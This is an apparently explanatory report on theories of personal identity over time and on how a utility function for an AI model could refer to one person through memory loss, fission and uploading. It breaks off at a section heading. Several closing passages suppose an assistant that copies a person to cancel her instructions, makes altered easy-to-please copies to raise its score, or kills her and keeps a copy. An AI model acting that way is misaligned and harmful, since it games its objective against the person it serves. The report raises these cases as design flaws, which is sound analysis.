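# Personal identity and whose preferences an AI should satisfy over time

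## How a utility function refers to a person over time

Personal identity over time is the question of what makes a past or future being one and the same as a person who exists now. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, mostly because it bears on survival after death, punishment, and the special concern people have for their own futures. It also arises for anyone who builds an AI system to act on one person's behalf for many years. One way to specify such a system is to give it a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and have the AI try to maximize the score. If the score is to depend on what a particular person wants, the rule has to identify that person and keep identifying her as she ages, forgets things and changes her mind.

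Suppose Ana, aged thirty, gives an AI the instruction "satisfy Ana's preferences", where a preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another at a given time. The instruction doesn't specify which later beings count as Ana. A seventy-year-old woman with Ana's body and memories presumably does, but it is less clear whether a patient with Ana's body and no memory of her life does. The being or beings the instruction refers to are its *referent*. The instruction also doesn't specify which moment of Ana's life supplies the preferences for judging an outcome. It could be when she gives the instruction, when the outcome occurs, or some mixture. A *person-stage* is a person as she is at one time or over a short stretch of time, and the *evaluating stage* is the person-stage whose preferences judge the outcome.

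Suppose the assistant manages Ana's savings and has to choose between two homes for her old age, forty years from now. It can predict her later tastes well enough to score each home both by her current preferences and by the ones she will have then.

| | Remote farmhouse | City flat |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at thirty | 10 | 4 |
| Ana at seventy | 2 | 9 |

The woman of seventy is clearly Ana, but the assistant still does not know which home to buy. Ana prefers the farmhouse at thirty and the flat at seventy. Adding the two rows favours the flat by thirteen to twelve, but only if a point at thirty is worth the same as a point at seventy, and nothing in the story guarantees that.

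Suppose instead that the evaluating stage is fixed, so that Ana's preferences at thirty decide everything. She wants "that I am comfortable when I am old" and cares much less about the comfort of strangers. At fifty, an illness destroys all her memories and most of her character. The woman who leaves the hospital will need expensive care at seventy, and the assistant must decide whether to pay for it out of Ana's savings. It knows Ana's full ranking at thirty, but that ranking contains the word "I", and the score of the care depends on whether "I" refers to the woman who receives it.

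If *u*ᵢ is the utility function that represents Ana's preferences at stage *i*, an assistant can maximise a weighted sum over her stages, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … . The question of the referent is which stages are Ana's, and the question of the evaluating stage is what weight each one gets. Putting all the weight on the first stage produces lock-in, the freezing of a person's preferences at one time. The two questions are related, since presumably only Ana's own stages should get any weight, and since her preferences about herself, which are part of each *u*ᵢ, depend on which stages count as hers. But knowing which stages are Ana's does not determine how to weight them.

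Medicine's default is to give a patient's most recent preference more weight than earlier ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, a patient signs up for a tooth operation but changes his mind before the day comes, and physicians must respect his later wish. This default assumes that the patient who backs out is the same person who signed up.

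Both questions come up in technical proposals, usually under other names. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) assigns utility functions to physical structures and includes the time in each structure's description, for a reason similar to the one behind Ana's "I". Without the time, two identical structures at different times would have the same utility function over all of history, so neither could want something for itself without wanting it for the other. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes two separate updates for an AI that serves humanity as a whole. The AI periodically relearns human values so that it doesn't keep serving old ones, and it also revises the set of beings who count as human. A designer could adopt either update without the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) asks how an AI should assist one person over an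 extended period, and objects to the common assumption that preferences don't change. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) also separates identity from goals, but in AI systems rather than people. A self can stay continuous with its past while its goals change, and an experimenter can have a preserved earlier state and the later state judge the same outcomes.

### Being one thing and being alike

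The question of whom a utility function refers to over time concerns numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. This differs from qualitative identity, which means being alike. Identical twins may be qualitatively identical in every respect anyone checks, but they are still two people. Ana is the same person at seventy as she was at seven, even though she has changed in almost every way.

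Ordinary speech blurs this. After a stroke, a daughter may say that her mother "is not the same person". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson points out that such remarks presuppose numerical identity: for someone to have become a different sort of person, she must have existed before the change and must exist after it. An assistant that took the daughter's words as evidence that its referent had gone would have misread them. (It might have reason to rethink the evaluating stage, which is another matter.)

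Numerical identity obeys strict logical rules. Everything is identical with itself. If *a* is *b*, then *b* is *a*. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, a rule called transitivity. One thing therefore cannot be identical with two. Suppose Ana is identical with a later being, B, and also with a later being, C. Then B is Ana and Ana is C, so B is C, and there is only one later being. If there are two, at least one of them is not Ana, however closely both resemble her.

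Identity is also all-or-nothing, because *a* and *b* are either one thing or two. Resemblance and evidence come in degrees. For example, a court can be fairly sure that the man in the dock is the man who left the village years ago. Thomas Reid drew this contrast in *Memory*, an essay in his eighteenth-century treatise on the intellectual powers. He held that evidence about other people's identity ranges from faint to certain, while the identity itself has no degrees. Some philosophers allow that in odd cases there may be no fact about whether *a* is *b*, but this indeterminacy is different from partial identity.

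Unlike identity, relations between person-stages can vary in degree and need not be one-to-one. For example, one stage can resemble another a little or a lot, and it can cause several later stages. Much of the theory of personal identity is an attempt to use such relations to build one that behaves like identity.

### Locke's account and Reid's officer

Discussions of personal identity still usually start from John Locke's *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke argued that what makes something the same over time depends on what kind of thing it is. An oak stays the same oak while all its matter changes, because one organised life continues in it, and Locke thought the same of a human being, which he called a "man". He distinguished a man from a person, which he defined as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself,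 the same thinking thing, in different times and places". He thought a person does this by consciousness, so a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts.

Locke argued that someone can be the same person as before without being the same man. He imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler and carrying with it the consciousness of the prince's past life. The result would be the same person as the prince and accountable for what the prince did, but he would be the same man as the cobbler, and everyone but himself would take him for the cobbler. Locke called "person" a "forensic term". It applies to agents who can answer for what they did and who care about their own happiness, and we use it to determine which past actions are theirs.

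Locke also noticed the problem of reference. He considered the objection that someone who permanently loses all memory of part of his life is still the one who lived it. He replied that "I" in this case refers only to the man. The name "Ana" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can refer to a human being or a Lockean person. Nobody needs to specify which for most of her life, but they do after her illness at fifty.

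Later philosophers compressed Locke's account into the *memory criterion*: a person at one time is a person at another if and only if one of them can remember an experience that the other had. Whether Locke himself held this is uncertain. In 1785 Reid aimed a famous objection at it, though the basic complaint is older and goes back to John Sergeant and George Berkeley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* gives the case in Reid's original words. A boy gets a flogging at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy standard, and at that time he remembers the flogging. Late in life he becomes a general, and he remembers taking the standard but has "absolutely lost the consciousness of his flogging". Then:

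1. The officer remembers the flogging, and remembering is sufficient for identity, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers taking the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, so the general is the boy.
4. The general cannot remember the flogging, and remembering is necessary for identity, so the general is not the boy.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The argument depends on both halves of the "if and only if", so dropping one half might avoid the contradiction. Jonathan Bennett, who prepared a modernised text of Reid, defends Locke by supposing that he offered consciousness as a sufficient condition and took elementary logic for granted. The general would then be the boy because he is the officer and the officer is the boy, whatever he has forgotten. This reading is charitable, but parts of Locke's text count against it. He wrote that an action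 he cannot recollect "will no more belong to me" than if some other being had done it, which looks very much like the half of the criterion Bennett wants to drop.

If a utility function used a program to collect every stage that counts as the same person by direct memory, the result would depend on the starting stage. Starting from the boy, the program would return the boy and the officer; from the general, the officer and the general; and from the officer, all three. The phrase "the man who robbed the orchard" could therefore refer to a different set of stages each time.

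### Butler's circle and the repairs

Joseph Butler raised a different objection in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He wrote that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal Identity", just as knowledge cannot constitute the truth it presupposes. Michael Ayers finds much the same point in Leibniz, who made it earlier but less elegantly.

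Suppose a seventy-year-old woman has a vivid impression of swimming in a frozen lake as a girl, and the assistant has to determine whether she is the girl who swam. By the memory criterion, she is if she really remembers the swim. But people can seem to remember things that happened to somebody else, and her impression is a genuine memory only if she was the one who swam. The assistant therefore can't apply the memory criterion without already knowing whether she is that girl.

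Reid agreed, and thought the mistake was to confuse evidence with what it is evidence for. Remembering that I did something gives me excellent grounds for believing I did it, but it does not make me the person who did it, and I might have done it and forgotten. Both men concluded that personal identity cannot be analyzed in other terms. The circularity objection alone does not establish this, because it shows only that one proposed analysis uses the notion it was supposed to explain, and a better analysis might not. David Wiggins, in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness*, thought we should look very critically at any attempt to demonstrate that the circle is irreducible.

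The standard fix for the circularity is *quasi-memory*, which Sydney Shoemaker developed in 1970. A person quasi-remembers an experience if they have an apparent memory of it, somebody had the experience, and the experience caused the apparent memory in the right sort of way. The definition leaves open who had the experience. So the assistant can in principle trace the cause of the old woman's apparent memory and establish that she quasi-remembers the swim before asking what this implies about who swam. Critics, including John McDowell, have disputed the notion, but it does at least remove the word that made the account circular.

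Defining personal identity by overlapping chains of memory avoids Reid's objection. The general need not remember the flogging to be the same person as the boy who was flogged, so long as he remembers being the officer at a time when the officer remembered it. A relation defined by such chains is transitive, because two chains joined end to end make a longer chain.

Even the repaired account fails to cover dreamless sleep. Nobody remembers anything from it, so no chain of memories or quasi-memories runs through it, and the sleeper in Ana's bed would not be Ana. The account can avoid this by not relying on memory alone. Ana's belief that Lisbon is in Portugal lasts through the night, and she has it in the morning because she had it while asleep. Her intentions, values and character traits last in the same way, so if all of these count as links, the chain continues through sleep.

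The rest of this report uses two terms. *Psychological connectedness* is the number and strength of direct links, such as memories, intentions and values, between two person-stages, so it comes in degrees. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness from one person-stage to another. Given a threshold for strong connectedness, continuity either holds or does not.

Suppose connectedness runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold for "strong" is 0.5. The boy and the officer might score 0.6, the officer and the general 0.6, and the boy and the general 0.1. The general is then continuous with the boy but barely connected to him. Continuity has the logical properties that a criterion of identity needs, except that one person could be continuous with two later people. It has these properties because it ignores how much is lost along the way, so Ana at thirty could be continuous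 with a woman who shares none of her values. A rule that used continuity to fix the referent would therefore not settle which of the two should choose the house.

### The rival accounts

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century accept some *psychological* account. In a common modern form, a later person is Ana if and only if she is uniquely psychologically continuous with Ana. "Uniquely" excludes fission, where one person has two or more successors, each as continuous with her as an ordinary later self would be. Supporters disagree about which causes of continuity count, for instance whether copying the contents of one brain into another would.

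*Animalism* is the view that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. On this view, Ana's psychology doesn't affect whether she persists, though it may matter a great deal to how others should treat her. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Hummel 2018) describes two cases on which animalists and psychological theorists disagree. If Ana falls into a permanent vegetative state, animalists hold that she is the patient in the bed, and psychological theorists deny it. If surgeons move her cerebrum, the part of the brain mainly responsible for thought and memory, into another living body, psychological theorists hold that Ana goes with it, while animalists hold that she stays behind.

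According to *narrative* accounts, the unity of a person's life is the unity of a story (Schechtman 2011, *Personal identity*). Experiences and actions become Ana's when she fits them correctly into the story she tells of her life. Marya Schechtman, a leading defender of this view, intends it to explain which characteristics are properly a person's own, so it does not always compete directly with the other accounts.

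Butler and Reid were *non-reductionists* about persons. They rejected reductionism, the view that a person's persistence consists only in physical and psychological facts, and held that there is a further fact about who is who. Some non-reductionists locate this fact in a soul. Others hold only that bodily and mental continuity are evidence of identity and that no informative list of conditions settles it.

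On a *four-dimensional* account, people extend through time as well as space, and a person-stage is part of a person in the way the first half is part of a football match. Ana's present stage is part of many longer things, including a series of stages unified by continuity, a shorter series unified by connectedness, and a whole animal life. The name "Ana" may not single out any one of them.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher whose main work on the subject appeared between 1971 and 1984, argued that identity is not what matters. On his view, Relation R gives Ana reason to care about a future being in the way she cares about herself. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause, and it could hold between Ana and someone who is not Ana. If he is right, an instruction that names a person and requires finding that same person later may have the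 wrong target.

### What a specification needs

People can leave most of this unsettled in daily life, and so can banks and courts. Animalists rely on this in their reply to the cerebrum transplant. They argue that the case is irrelevant to everyday questions, and that in every actual case where we take someone to have survived, a living human organism has survived too. This reply has some force as a defence of a theory about us.

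If a utility function depends on whether Ana is comfortable, it must specify whether any being is Ana in every outcome the AI could bring about. This includes outcomes that have never occurred, because the AI compares outcomes before any of them happens. If the function leaves this unspecified, the calculation either fails or counts the being as a stranger, which is itself an answer about who is Ana. A mistake about a rare case can still do harm, because the AI may be able to bring that case about. For example, if the rule counts anyone with Ana's memories as Ana, and the AI can produce a contented being with those memories more easily than it can please the woman who gave the instruction, the rule favours producing one. Locke apologised for "suppositions that will look strange to some readers", but a system that could alter or transfer memories would have to score several of them as options.

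The wording of the rule can also leave some cases undecided. Olson observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that philosophers often ask when a person at one time is a *person* at another. By the usual definitions, a human being in a vegetative state is not a person, so an answer to that question doesn't settle whether Ana could be that patient. The rule has to specify when Ana is identical with *something* that exists later, whatever kind of thing it is.

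A designer might specify a procedure instead of a criterion. For humanity as a whole, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the current members of the set decide by consensus who belongs to it next, which would let in deserving beings created by novel means. The procedure can be applied to candidates that nobody foresaw. Applied to one person, it would have Ana decide at each step who counts as Ana at the next. Her current judgment would then determine whom the utility function refers to, so the designer would have to say which stage's judgment has authority before knowing which later beings are Ana.

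The AI also needs access to the facts, even if they settle every case. Hummel mentions a version of the soul view, which Parfit called the Featureless Cartesian View, on which personal identity can be independent of anything observable. On that view, there could be a true answer about the woman who left the hospital at fifty that the assistant could not discover by examining her brain, body or history.

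## A person who is copied

In a case of fission, two later women might each have all of Ana's memories, intentions and values, but at most one of them could be Ana. An assistant told to "satisfy Ana's preferences" would have two candidates for "Ana", and the two women would soon want different things.

### Two men who remember being Guy Fawkes

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, put the problem in its modern form in 1957. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011), a man called Charles claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up Parliament in 1605. Everything he says that historians can check fits the evidence, and the rest is plausible and even explains facts that had puzzled them. If this could happen to Charles, it could happen at the same time to his brother Robert. Each brother would then have an equally good claim to have become Fawkes,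 but they cannot both be him.

Williams then drew the contested conclusion that Charles is not Fawkes even if nothing happens to Robert. According to *Possibility of reincarnation*, he reasoned that Robert's absence has nothing to do with the relation between Charles and Fawkes, so it can't be what makes them the same man.

The usual reply is to require uniqueness, so that Charles is Fawkes only if nobody else is equally continuous with Fawkes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sets out two requirements that Williams thought this reply breaks. First, whether a future person is Ana must depend only on the relation between the two of them, not on what happens to other people. Second, because identity matters so much, it cannot depend on a trivial fact. Parfit tests the reply on a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica from new matter on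 Mars. If any reliable cause of continuity will do, the man on Mars is the traveller. But suppose scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, receive the same data and later build a second replica. The uniqueness requirement then implies that when the second replica wakes, the traveller on Mars ceases to exist and a new person takes over his brain and body, although the people around him notice nothing.

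Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, rejected the first requirement. His *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) proposes the *closest continuer* theory, on which a later person is Ana if she continues Ana closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. If two people tie, neither is Ana. Nozick's model was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers. If a few members flee to Istanbul and keep meeting, they may reasonably think they are the Circle until they learn that a larger group has kept meeting in America. Whether the Istanbul group is the Circle therefore depends on what happened to people they had lost touch with.

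The objection is that people, unlike clubs, can't easily be believed to stop existing because somebody made a better continuer of them elsewhere. Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, replies that numerical identity can depend on outside facts, much as being an only child depends on having no siblings. This makes Nozick's theory coherent, but it also makes identity look less important. A boy isn't harmed when he stops being an only child because his parents have a baby in another town. The theory would also be awkward for an assistant to use. The assistant could follow every cell in Ana's body and still not know whether she was Ana, because a closer continuer might exist somewhere it couldn't look.

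Williams himself thought that identity required bodily continuity. Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) raises the objection that a body might split in two as well. Parfit reports two answers from Williams. First, anyone who traced the full history of a body would have to discover a split, whereas someone could trace the traveller from Earth to Mars and never learn about Io. Second, and more importantly, a split is part of the physical history of the thing that splits, so a bodily criterion doesn't make identity depend on outsiders. The second answer has some force, but it doesn't help with a patient who could have survived with either half of her brain.

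### The division of a brain

Parfit's case, which he took from David Wiggins, concerns identical triplets. In this version, Ana is one of them. An accident fatally injures her body and destroys her two sisters' brains. Surgeons divide Ana's brain and transplant one half into each sister's body. Two women wake up, here called Bea and Cleo. Each has Ana's character, seems to remember Ana's life and believes that she is Ana.

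The argument starts from two simpler cases. If surgeons moved Ana's whole brain into a sister's body, most people would agree on reflection that Ana had a new body (animalists dissent in some versions of this case). And people have survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere of the brain. It seems to follow that Ana would survive if surgeons transplanted half of her brain and destroyed the other half. Parfit concedes that a complete division will probably never be possible, because nobody could split the lower brain without damaging it, but he regards this as a technical obstacle. He thinks the part that might have seemed impossible in principle, one stream of consciousness becoming two, has already happened in patients whose surgeons disconnected their hemispheres.

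Suppose Ana survives as neither woman. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Ana would have survived as Bea if the surgeons had thrown Cleo's half away, so their success with Cleo must have killed her.

Suppose instead that she survives as just one of them. The halves are exactly alike, and the women are too at first, so nothing seems to make Ana one rather than the other. Someone who believes in souls can say that her soul went to one of them, but then nobody, including the two women, could find out which. Each would feel certain that she was Ana and would know that the other was equally certain on the same grounds.

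The remaining possibility is that Ana survives as both, which philosophers have tried to make sense of in several ways. Bea and Cleo may be one person with two bodies and a divided mind. In his 1971 paper on division, Parfit treated this as the least unsatisfactory description for anyone who thinks survival must mean identity, but by 1984 he thought it distorted the concept of a person too much. Bea and Cleo could live at opposite ends of the Earth, forget each other's faces, and meet years later for a game of tennis. On this description, one person would be playing against herself without knowing it. Alternatively, Bea and Cleo may be two people who together compose Ana, as the Pope's three crowns compose one crown. If they fought a duel and one died, it would be unclear whether this was a murder, a suicide or both, and how many people were left.

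### The argument for Relation R

Parfit thinks the search for the right verdict rests on a mistake, because "neither", "one" and "both" all describe the same outcome if there are no souls or anything similar. In that outcome, two women each have half of Ana's brain and full psychological continuity with her. He compares the case to the French Socialist Party's split in 1881. Someone who knows everything the members did can still ask whether the old party survived, but would learn nothing from the answer. Parfit still thinks the best description of Ana's division is that she is neither woman, because she can't be both and picking one would be arbitrary.

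He denies that this makes the operation as bad as death. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If Cleo's half of the brain had failed, Ana would have survived as Bea.
2. Ana's relation to Bea is the same in itself whether or not Cleo wakes up.
3. So when both wake, Ana's relation to Bea contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and so does her relation to Cleo.
4. Ana is not identical with either of them.
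5. So identity is not what matters in survival.

She has Relation R with each of them, and Parfit concludes that this relation is what matters. He expresses the difference between R and personal identity as PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity and U is R's holding uniquely, between one present person and only one future person. The operation removes U, and he says that to treat this as death is "to confuse two with zero".

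A critic can reply that U might be what gives R its value. Parfit answers that the nature of Ana's relation to Bea must matter most, and Cleo's existence doesn't change that. This principle isn't obvious, since people care about some things that depend on outsiders, such as being somebody's only husband. Parfit grants that uniqueness makes some difference. If Ana's main ambition is to write a certain book, Bea and Cleo will both want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. Someone who loves Ana can't give Bea and Cleo each undivided attention. But a woman torn between becoming a novelist and a philosopher could look forward to both careers. These are reasons to think division somewhat worse or better than an ordinary future, but it is hard to see how they could make it as bad as death.

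Parfit also holds that any cause of R will do, so having a replica on Mars is about as good as ordinary survival. He admits that he doesn't fully feel this. He would be afraid when about to press the button, just as he is afraid when he looks down through a window at the top of a skyscraper, even though he knows he is safe.

If Parfit is right, Ana has reason to want her assistant to look after both Bea and Cleo. Her instruction could refer to whoever is R-related to her, so that it would still apply after she is copied. But Parfit's argument does not determine how much weight each woman's preferences should get when they disagree.

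### Two people from the start

David Lewis, an American philosopher, thought that Parfit had given up on identity too soon. On the four-dimensional account, a person is a series of stages, and Lewis took it to be the longest series whose stages are all R-related to each other. Bea before and after the operation is one such series, and Cleo before and after it is another. They share every stage up to the operation, the way two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. There were therefore two people all along, and each survives. It follows that it can never happen that one person enters a fission machine and two come out, a consequence described in lecture notes from NYU.

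This seems to put two people in Ana's bed on the night before the operation. Lewis answered that we can count people by identity at a time, so that people who share their present stage count as one for now. In the same way, if two roads coincide where Jane has to cross them, we tell her to cross one road. Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, objects that this isn't counting, because to count things is to find out how many distinct ones there are. He thinks Jane wants to know how many road *segments* she must cross. If a single winding road crossed her path three times, the helpful answer would be "three".

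The method of counting would matter to an assistant that gives each person equal weight. If the assistant counts strictly by identity, a woman who will be copied into a hundred successors next year is already a hundred people and should get a hundred units of weight today. The assistant would need to know the future to work out how many people it was serving. Under Lewis's method, she would get one unit until she divides.

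In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects that on Lewis's account the wrong person survives. Suppose Bea dies soon after the operation and Cleo lives to be ninety. Before the operation, Bea's current stage is R-related to Cleo's old age, so if R is what matters, Bea has what matters in survival. But Bea will be dead by the time Cleo reaches old age.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that before the operation Bea can't have a wish to survive that is hers alone. One shared stage does the thinking for both women, so any wish it has belongs to both. If they know what is coming, they can have only a plural desire, either a weak desire that at least one of them survives or a strong desire that all of them do. The weak desire is satisfied even if Bea dies, and Lewis thinks it is the one we mostly have. He offers a test from a novel by Justin Leiber, in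 which a company records a client's mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a new body if the client dies. Anyone content with such a policy has the weak desire.

Sider is not persuaded, because something can be bad for a person who cannot want anything about it. For example, it is bad for a man in a coma that somebody will torture him after he recovers. So even if Bea cannot form a separate wish, it seems wrong that Cleo's future matters to her as her own. If it did, and Cleo were going to be tortured while Bea lay on a beach in Hawaii, Bea would have reason to fear something that will never happen to her. Lewis's distinction is useful even if this objection succeeds. When someone who might be copied says "Keep me alive", they could be expressing either the weak or the strong desire, and an assistant that assumed the weak one could let Bea die as long as Cleo was safe.

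### People as stages

Sider's own proposal is that people *are* stages. Ana is her present stage, and "Ana will be old" is true because some later stage is old and stands in the right relation to her. Katherine Hawley, a British philosopher, defended a similar view in *How Things Persist* (2001). On this view, there is only one stage in the bed the night before the division, and so only one person. Ana will be Bea, because Bea stands in the right relation to her, and Ana will be Cleo for the same reason. It doesn't follow that she will be *both* Bea and Cleo, since no single later stage is both. Sider can therefore keep both the ordinary belief that what matters to Ana is what will happen to her and the belief that continuity is what matters.

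Many philosophers find the view absurd at first, because it seems to make Ana's old age something that happens to somebody else. Sider replies that Ana herself has the property of going to be old, and that the later stage is only part of the explanation of what having this property means. He borrows the reply from Lewis, who said something similar about what might have happened to a person.

Sider finds another objection harder to answer. If people are momentary stages and time is continuous, infinitely many people have sat in his office in the last hour. He concedes that when we count people over a stretch of time, "person" refers to the whole series of stages instead. That switch is tolerable in conversation, but a designer who liked the stage view would also have to make it in a utility function that adds up scores for each person over the next fifty years, and the series overlap as they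 do on Lewis's account. Adding up scores over moments of life would avoid the switch, but it would give more weight to people who live longer.

### Uploading

The technology most likely to produce such cases is the emulation of a brain on a computer, known as *uploading*. By 2026 neuroscientists had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and run simplified simulations of it, but nobody had emulated a human brain.

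In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes three main forms of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record it layer by layer and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time. Non-destructive uploading records the brain and leaves it running. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious but might still be a different person, as an identical twin is.

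He gives an argument on each side. The argument that destructive uploading kills people starts with a non-destructive scan that leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends, so DigiDave is not Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the body survives, it is hard to see how destroying the body could make him Dave.

In the opposing argument, engineers replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. No single replacement seems to kill him, and since identity is transitive, the artificial system after a hundred months is Dave. If he can survive this over years, he can presumably survive it over hours or minutes. In the limiting case, the engineers replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading, and Dave survives that too.

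The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument fails. Chalmers thinks the optimist should treat non-destructive uploading as fission, with Dave surviving, in Parfit's sense, as both the original and the upload. He thinks the pessimist should say that the intermediate systems in gradual uploading make a difference to survival, just as a ship whose planks are replaced one by one is arguably the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is not. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload, and is reasonably confident only that a person survives gradual uploading. Philosophers were also divided in a 2009 survey that he cites. Of 931 respondents, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 31 per cent towards the view that it is death. Those who held a psychological view of identity favoured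 survival by 67 per cent to 22, and those who held a biological view favoured death by 70 per cent to 12.

Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that an upload is not you. If you survive only when there is a single candidate to be you, a harmless brain scan would be fatal whenever somebody used the data to make a second person. Martians could end Olson's existence in mid-sentence by scanning him from a distance and making a copy. A rule that the person with the original body survives if there is one, but that nobody needs the original body once it is gone, looks made up to avoid this result. Olson also imagines a British society that wants to make a replica of Wittgenstein from an old brain scan, to answer questions about his work without troubling the man himself. An Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself. If uploading works, it seems that both societies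 would have to do exactly the same thing.

Olson thinks these troubles arise because people are material things, which can exchange all their matter over time but not all at once. Nobody can send a shoe by telegraph, and he thinks the same is true of an organism or a brain. His view explains the Wittgenstein case well, since both societies would get a replica. It is a weaker objection to gradual uploading, where some of the old matter stays in place until the last step. Olson doubts that anyone would defend uploading for gradual cases only, but Chalmers comes fairly close to doing so.

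A defender of uploading can also fall back on Parfit and say that an upload has what matters whether or not it is you. Olson responds by imagining that kidnappers scan him without harming him, then let him choose whether they torture the man with his body or the person in the computer. If uploading preserved what matters, he should be indifferent, but he is sure that he wouldn't be, even if he were completely selfish. Parfit could attribute this to the same stubborn fear that Parfit himself feels at the skyscraper window. But Parfit's own argument relies on the intuition that double success isn't death, so he can't dismiss all intuitions. Olson admits that he is not very confident about what matters either.

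Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, tries to accommodate both sides. The word "the" appears about twenty times on a page, as twenty *tokens*, but it is one English word, a single *type*. *Hamlet* is also a type, and it still exists although Shakespeare's manuscript does not. Walker proposes that personal identity has the same two senses. Destroying Ana's body and making a thousand replicas ends the token and preserves the type. To show that the type matters, he imagines that a stroke will badly damage your mind tonight, and that aliens can make a healthy replica of you but will let only one of the two bodies survive. Most of the people he asked would choose the replica.

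Olson objects to the related idea that a person *is* a pattern, because people change, as when they fall asleep and wake up, and patterns don't. Walker can reply that the sleeper is a token. But this concedes the main point for an assistant, which is that tokens are what change. Unlike two copies of *Hamlet*, which contain the same lines, Bea and Cleo will soon disagree, and the type they share doesn't determine which of them should get her way.

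Walker also suggests that if the metaphysical arguments are evenly balanced, society may choose a rule based on its effects. If the law treated a replica as a new person, a murderer could step into a replicating machine and leave nobody to punish. This is not evidence about what identity is, but a designer who needs a workable rule could reason the same way about debts and promises, and would not want Ana to escape hers by being copied.

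### How much weight each copy gets

Suppose Ana and her brother Omar jointly owned a fund before the operation, and their assistant spends it on whichever home has the highest total score. A year after the operation, Bea and Cleo want different things.

| | Farmhouse | City flat | Cottage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Omar | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The assistant's choice depends on how it weights the two women. Omar always has one unit of weight.

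| Rule | Farmhouse | City flat | Cottage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's preferences lapse | 3 | 2 | 9 | Cottage |
| Bea inherits them | 13 | 7 | 10 | Farmhouse |
| Cleo inherits them | 4 | 12 | 11 | City flat |
| Bea and Cleo share one unit | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | Cottage |
| Each has a full unit | 14 | 17 | 12 | City flat |

If identity requires uniqueness, or if the two women tie under Nozick's theory, Ana is neither of them. Her preferences then lapse if the instruction refers only to her, and Omar gets his cottage by default. This rule also lets anyone who can secretly copy a person cancel her instructions. An assistant might even have a reason to copy Ana itself. If an illness keeps her score at −5 whatever happens, copying her makes her preferences lapse and raises her contribution to zero. A designer could avoid this by keeping Ana's last preferences from before the operation,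 but this is lock-in, and she might have wanted a home that neither woman can now stand.

It makes sense for one successor to inherit everything if she continues the original person more closely than the other does, or if she has the original body after a non-destructive scan. In Parfit's symmetrical case, where the two have equal claims, a coin toss would have to decide who inherits, and the loser would get nothing from savings she remembers earning.

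Relation R and the stage view both support counting both women, but neither settles whether they should share one unit of weight or have one each. Lewis's account makes one each look natural, since it treats Bea and Cleo as two people. Sharing is fairer to Omar, who agreed to a joint fund with one sister.

The effect on others grows with the number of copies. Suppose a town of sixty people has an assistant that must fund either a clinic or a theatre. Ana prefers the theatre by 6 points, and each of the other fifty-nine prefers the clinic by 6, so the clinic wins by 354 to 6. If a hundred successors who share Ana's preference replace her and each has full weight, the theatre wins by 600 to 354, although nobody has changed their mind. If the successors share one unit of weight, the clinic still wins by 354 to 6.

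Full weight also gives the assistant a reason to make copies that are easy to please. Suppose Ana's life scores 5, and the assistant can raise it to 9 by spending £1,000 on her. For £10, it can instead make a copy of her that is altered to be perfectly happy looking at a blank wall, and whose life scores 10. Spending the £1,000 on a hundred such copies gives a total of 5 + (100 × 10) = 1,005, compared with 9 for helping Ana.

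Sharing one unit protects the rest of the town from the copies, but not Ana. She and the copies would have an average score of 1,005 ÷ 101, or about 9.95, which is still more than 9. Nozick's rule does better at first, because Ana is her own closest continuer and the copies get no weight while she is alive. But an assistant could score 10 by painlessly killing Ana and leaving one altered copy, if the copy was close enough to count.

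A more promising rule lets Ana keep her whole unit unless she chooses to give part of it to a successor. The assistant then gains nothing by making copies on its own initiative. The rule doesn't cover Parfit's operation, where no original remains, so it would need a default such as equal shares.

### Votes, and lives that are exactly alike

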